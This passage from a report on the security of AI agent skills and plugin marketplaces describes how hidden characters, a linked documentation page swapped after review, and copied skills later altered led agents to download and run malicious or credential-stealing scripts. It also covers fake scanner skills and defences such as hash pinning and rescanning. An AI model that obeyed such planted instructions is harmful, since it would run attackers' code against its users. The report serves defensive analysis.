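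| Another language model | Change that model's decision | Pass on only fixed fields |

Certain character sequences make a terminal, the text window in which developers run commands, move the cursor, change colours or erase a line. An attacker can put these control codes in a file name, so a tool could print them even if it never quotes a file's contents. The security organisation OWASP warns that invisible characters can also carry instructions for an agent. A report that copied those characters would pass the instructions to the next model that reads it.

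A tool therefore has to escape the text separately for each destination by converting its special characters into harmless equivalents. Text that is safe on a web page may still contain terminal codes.

Escaping doesn't remove a false statement or an ordinary English instruction, so the tool should also quote sparingly. A file name, a line number and an excerpt of perhaps 200 characters are enough for most findings. The report should label the excerpt as untrusted text from the extension and keep it visibly separate from the tool's text. A model's summary needs a similar label, because it may repeat claims made by the extension's author. These labels help people more than models, which may follow an instruction even when it is labelled untrusted.

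The full raw text belongs in a separate file that opens only as plain text. A report should also show malicious addresses in a form that software won't turn into working links. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* changes the beginning of each address and puts brackets around a dot, which scanners could do automatically.

Removing quotations would make reports safer but much less useful. Workloft's staff had to read every severe finding to learn that nearly all were false. If the reports had given only a rule name and a line number, the staff would have had to open the file each time.

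### A page that changed after the review

A verdict describes an extension at the time of the scan, but people may use the extension months later. The security firm AIR demonstrated this problem in June 2026 with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch.

Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found no malicious code in the skill's files. They contained instructions for the agent to install Stitch's software by following online documentation, to treat that documentation as authoritative and to spare the user the technical details. An honest author might write the same instructions for a new product. The only thing wrong was the address of the documentation, which belonged to AIR, not Google.

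At first, the link led to the genuine documentation. The Hacker News (2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried marked the skill safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those on skills.sh. The maintainers of a GitHub skill collection with about 36,000 stars (users' bookmarks) accepted the skill after a few days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram. AIR then replaced the page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a real attacker's script could have read files or reached internal systems.

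AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed this figure, and AIR was about to launch a managed skill marketplace. The demonstration would be a serious warning even if the true number were much smaller. In September, Hoppe found that the skill was still in the GitHub collection.

Scanners can detect this kind of risk, though evidently not reliably. In February, a Snyk audit on skills.sh's *Creating and Managing Plugin Marketplaces* (2026) warned that a different skill fetched outside content that could control the agent. A reviewer who compared the address with Google's real one, a step in Anthropic's review checklist, could also have caught AIR's skill before the page changed.

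### Clean copies that turned malicious

Attackers used a similar delay in July, but changed the skills themselves. According to Zenity Labs, somebody copied the public code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name. The copied skills had appeared on skills.sh by 5 July, when they were still harmless. On 11 July, the attacker added the same malicious setup document in seven places, with instructions for the agent to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys.

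The main skill files described ordinary tasks and sent the agent to the setup document only if Paperclip needed installing. Some skills contained no harmful command but referred the agent to another skill that led to it. A scanner that read each SKILL.md separately could have missed the attack even after 11 July.

Zenity Labs found the skills on 1 August while running a large batch of skills in a sandbox. GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The skills had been malicious for about three weeks. By contrast, when the same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, other researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour.

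The skills' counters total more than 1.7 million installations, but Zenity Labs stresses that this isn't the number of people who installed them. Several skills had counters near 300,000, so many users probably installed the whole family and added to every counter. The total also includes installations from before 11 July.

### Tying a verdict to what people use

Several things can change after a review, and each needs its own control.

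| What changes | Control | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The extension's files | Install only the version with the reviewed fingerprint | Harm that the review missed |
| A linked page | Give the agent the stored copy | The copy goes out of date |
| A package that the extension installs | Fix the exact version and its fingerprint | Harm already in that version |
| A remote server's answers | Limit what the agent can send, and watch for changes in the tool list | The server behaves differently with the same list |
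| The scanner's rules or model | Scan installed extensions again | An attack that the new version also misses |

Pinning means fixing an extension to one version. OWASP recommends pinning to a content hash, which is a fingerprint of the files, because an extension's owner may be able to attach the same version number to different files. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced the `gh skill` command, which can pin a skill to a release or to an exact commit (a recorded state of the repository). It also lets publishers make releases immutable, so even an administrator can't alter them.

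GitHub's command records a skill's source in SKILL.md, so the record stays with the file when somebody copies it. But anyone who can edit the file can change the record, so a company should keep its own inventory elsewhere. OWASP suggests listing each skill's version, hash and the time of its last check.

Pinning a skill is useful only after somebody has reviewed that exact version. A user who pinned a Paperclip skill before 11 July would have kept a harmless copy, but one who pinned it the next day would have kept the malicious one. Pinning also delays security fixes, because `gh skill` skips pinned skills when it updates the others.

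Not pinning a skill's version can be risky inside a company too. If a program that uses Anthropic's API doesn't specify a version, it gets the latest one. Anthropic warns that a new version uploaded by anyone in the workspace then immediately changes what the company's agents run.

Pinning would not have helped with AIR's skill, whose files never changed. The stored copy of the documentation would have helped only if the agent had read it instead of the live page. Remote MCP servers are harder to control. Red Hat (2026) points out that a server's owner can change the server's answers without a commit, a review or an automated test, and pinning the server's address in a plugin does not prevent this.

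Rescanning detects a change but doesn't prevent it. With one check a day, a change made at a random time goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average, even if the next scan catches it. On the day the Paperclip skills became malicious, skills.sh's list of trending skills showed 46,600 installations for six of them. Marketplaces can reduce this risk by distributing the old version until the new one passes. Anthropic says its plugin directory does this, and that if a new version fails the security scan, later versions also wait for a reviewer.

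Unchanged files need new scans too, because scanners improve. A stored verdict should therefore expire when the operator updates the rules or the model. Otherwise, a service that returns old results for unchanged files, as Anthropic's does, could keep approving a skill that its current scanner would block.

### Malicious and compromised scanners

In February 2026, Snyk's *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* reported that SkillGuard, a ClawHub skill that claimed to scan other skills, tried to install a harmful program while pretending to update its list of threats. Snyk says hundreds of people installed it before ClawHub removed it. The same month, Koi found more fake security scanners among 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

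Snyk also tested Skill Defender, a non-malicious community scanner. The scanner found no problems in a test skill that secretly sent the computer's name to a server, but it reported 20 problems in its own files, which contained the suspicious phrases it searches for. Snyk sells a competing scanner, but it describes the test clearly enough for others to repeat it.

A scanner that is itself a skill runs inside the agent it is supposed to protect, often with the user's full access, and text in another skill can influence that agent during the scan. OWASP recommends treating such a scanner's results as advisory and never using one as the only check.

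Established security products can also become dangerous. On 22 April 2026, attackers compromised KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx that checks configuration files. Trend Micro reports that the attackers distributed altered versions through Docker Hub, extension stores for code editors, and GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs. They then used stolen access tokens to hijack a package from the password manager Bitwarden. Two days later, in the same campaign, attackers made another project's release system build and sign a malicious package. A valid signature in such a case shows which system built the package, but not that the package is safe.

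An operator should therefore treat the scanner as another extension, pinning it by hash and running it without credentials or general network access. After each update, the operator can test it on a few known harmful and harmless skills before relying on it. This would catch a broken scanner, though not one that works correctly only during the test. Delaying every update could hold back urgent rules, so it helps if the rules arrive separately as plain data that can't run code.

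### Curated sources or scanning

Trail of Bits concludes from its tests that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills. It strongly discourages using skills.sh, ClawHub and similar marketplaces for agents that do sensitive work. It recommends that companies instead choose skills from known sources, pin them, and control who can add or update them. Trail of Bits has some stake in this approach because it publishes its own curated collection, but its main argument is sound, since an attacker can keep revising a skill until a fixed scanner passes it.

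Curation can fail too. Maintainers approved each addition to the GitHub collection that accepted AIR's skill. Curators need to check the outside addresses and keep control of later changes, and a high star count doesn't show that they do either of these things.

The main reason for scanning is the volume of skills to review. If ClawHub received 500 skills a day and a person spent ten minutes on each, reviewing them would take 83 hours a day. Reading only the 44 or so that Cisco's rules would flag would take about seven hours, but those rules would miss two-thirds of the malicious skills.

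Few defenders of scanning recommend relying on it alone. OpenClaw says passing a scan doesn't replace the user's judgement, and Anthropic says its scans complement a manual review but don't replace it. A company that needs a few dozen skills can combine the two, using a scanner to reject the obvious attacks and having a person read the rest before anyone installs them. The bank Nubank has built a system for reviewing skills before its developers receive them, according to AI Engineer.

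For a company like that, Trail of Bits is probably right that public marketplaces aren't worth the risk. A public marketplace can't curate every submission without refusing most of them, so scanning is better than publishing everything unchecked. The decision is harder for an individual with no curator, who may have only a scanner's pass to rely on.

### What users could get in late 2026

| Service | Check | Main gap |
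| --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub | Each release, with SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawScan | Linked pages can change later |
| skills.sh | Dated audits from Snyk, Socket and Gen | Skills can change after the audit |
| GitHub's `gh skill` | No verification by GitHub | The user has to inspect the skill |
| Anthropic's plugin directory | Every version, with a reviewer for some | Some later versions go live without a reviewer |
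| Anthropic's Enterprise plans | Uploaded and edited skills and plugins | No scans of MCP servers or skills uploaded through the API |

By default, a reviewer publishes each new version of a plugin in Anthropic's directory, but Anthropic can let a plugin's later versions go live automatically if they pass its checks. Claude Code turns on automatic updates by default for most official Anthropic marketplaces, but not for community or third-party ones. Users of official marketplaces therefore get fixes sooner but depend more on Anthropic's checks of each new version.

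Scanning has been on by default since 2 October 2026 for Enterprise customers who had not already chosen a setting. It doesn't cover skills the organisation already had when scanning was turned on, or customers with certain privacy arrangements, such as managing their own encryption keys. Skills are available on every plan, including the free one, according to Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude*.

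Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) criticises this arrangement because Enterprise plans require at least 20 seats, while Microsoft scans every extension in its VS Code marketplace for free. The article overstates the problem by saying that only Enterprise customers get any malware check, since Anthropic also scans the plugins in its public directory. The criticism is still fair for skills that people upload themselves. A ten-person company has to review those without Anthropic's scanner, although it is less likely than a large company to have security staff.

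On Anthropic's Team plans, members can by default publish skills to the whole organisation without review, but a company can choose a setting that requires an owner to approve each one. Requiring approval gives smaller companies a basic form of curation, provided the owner reads the files and checks where the links lead.
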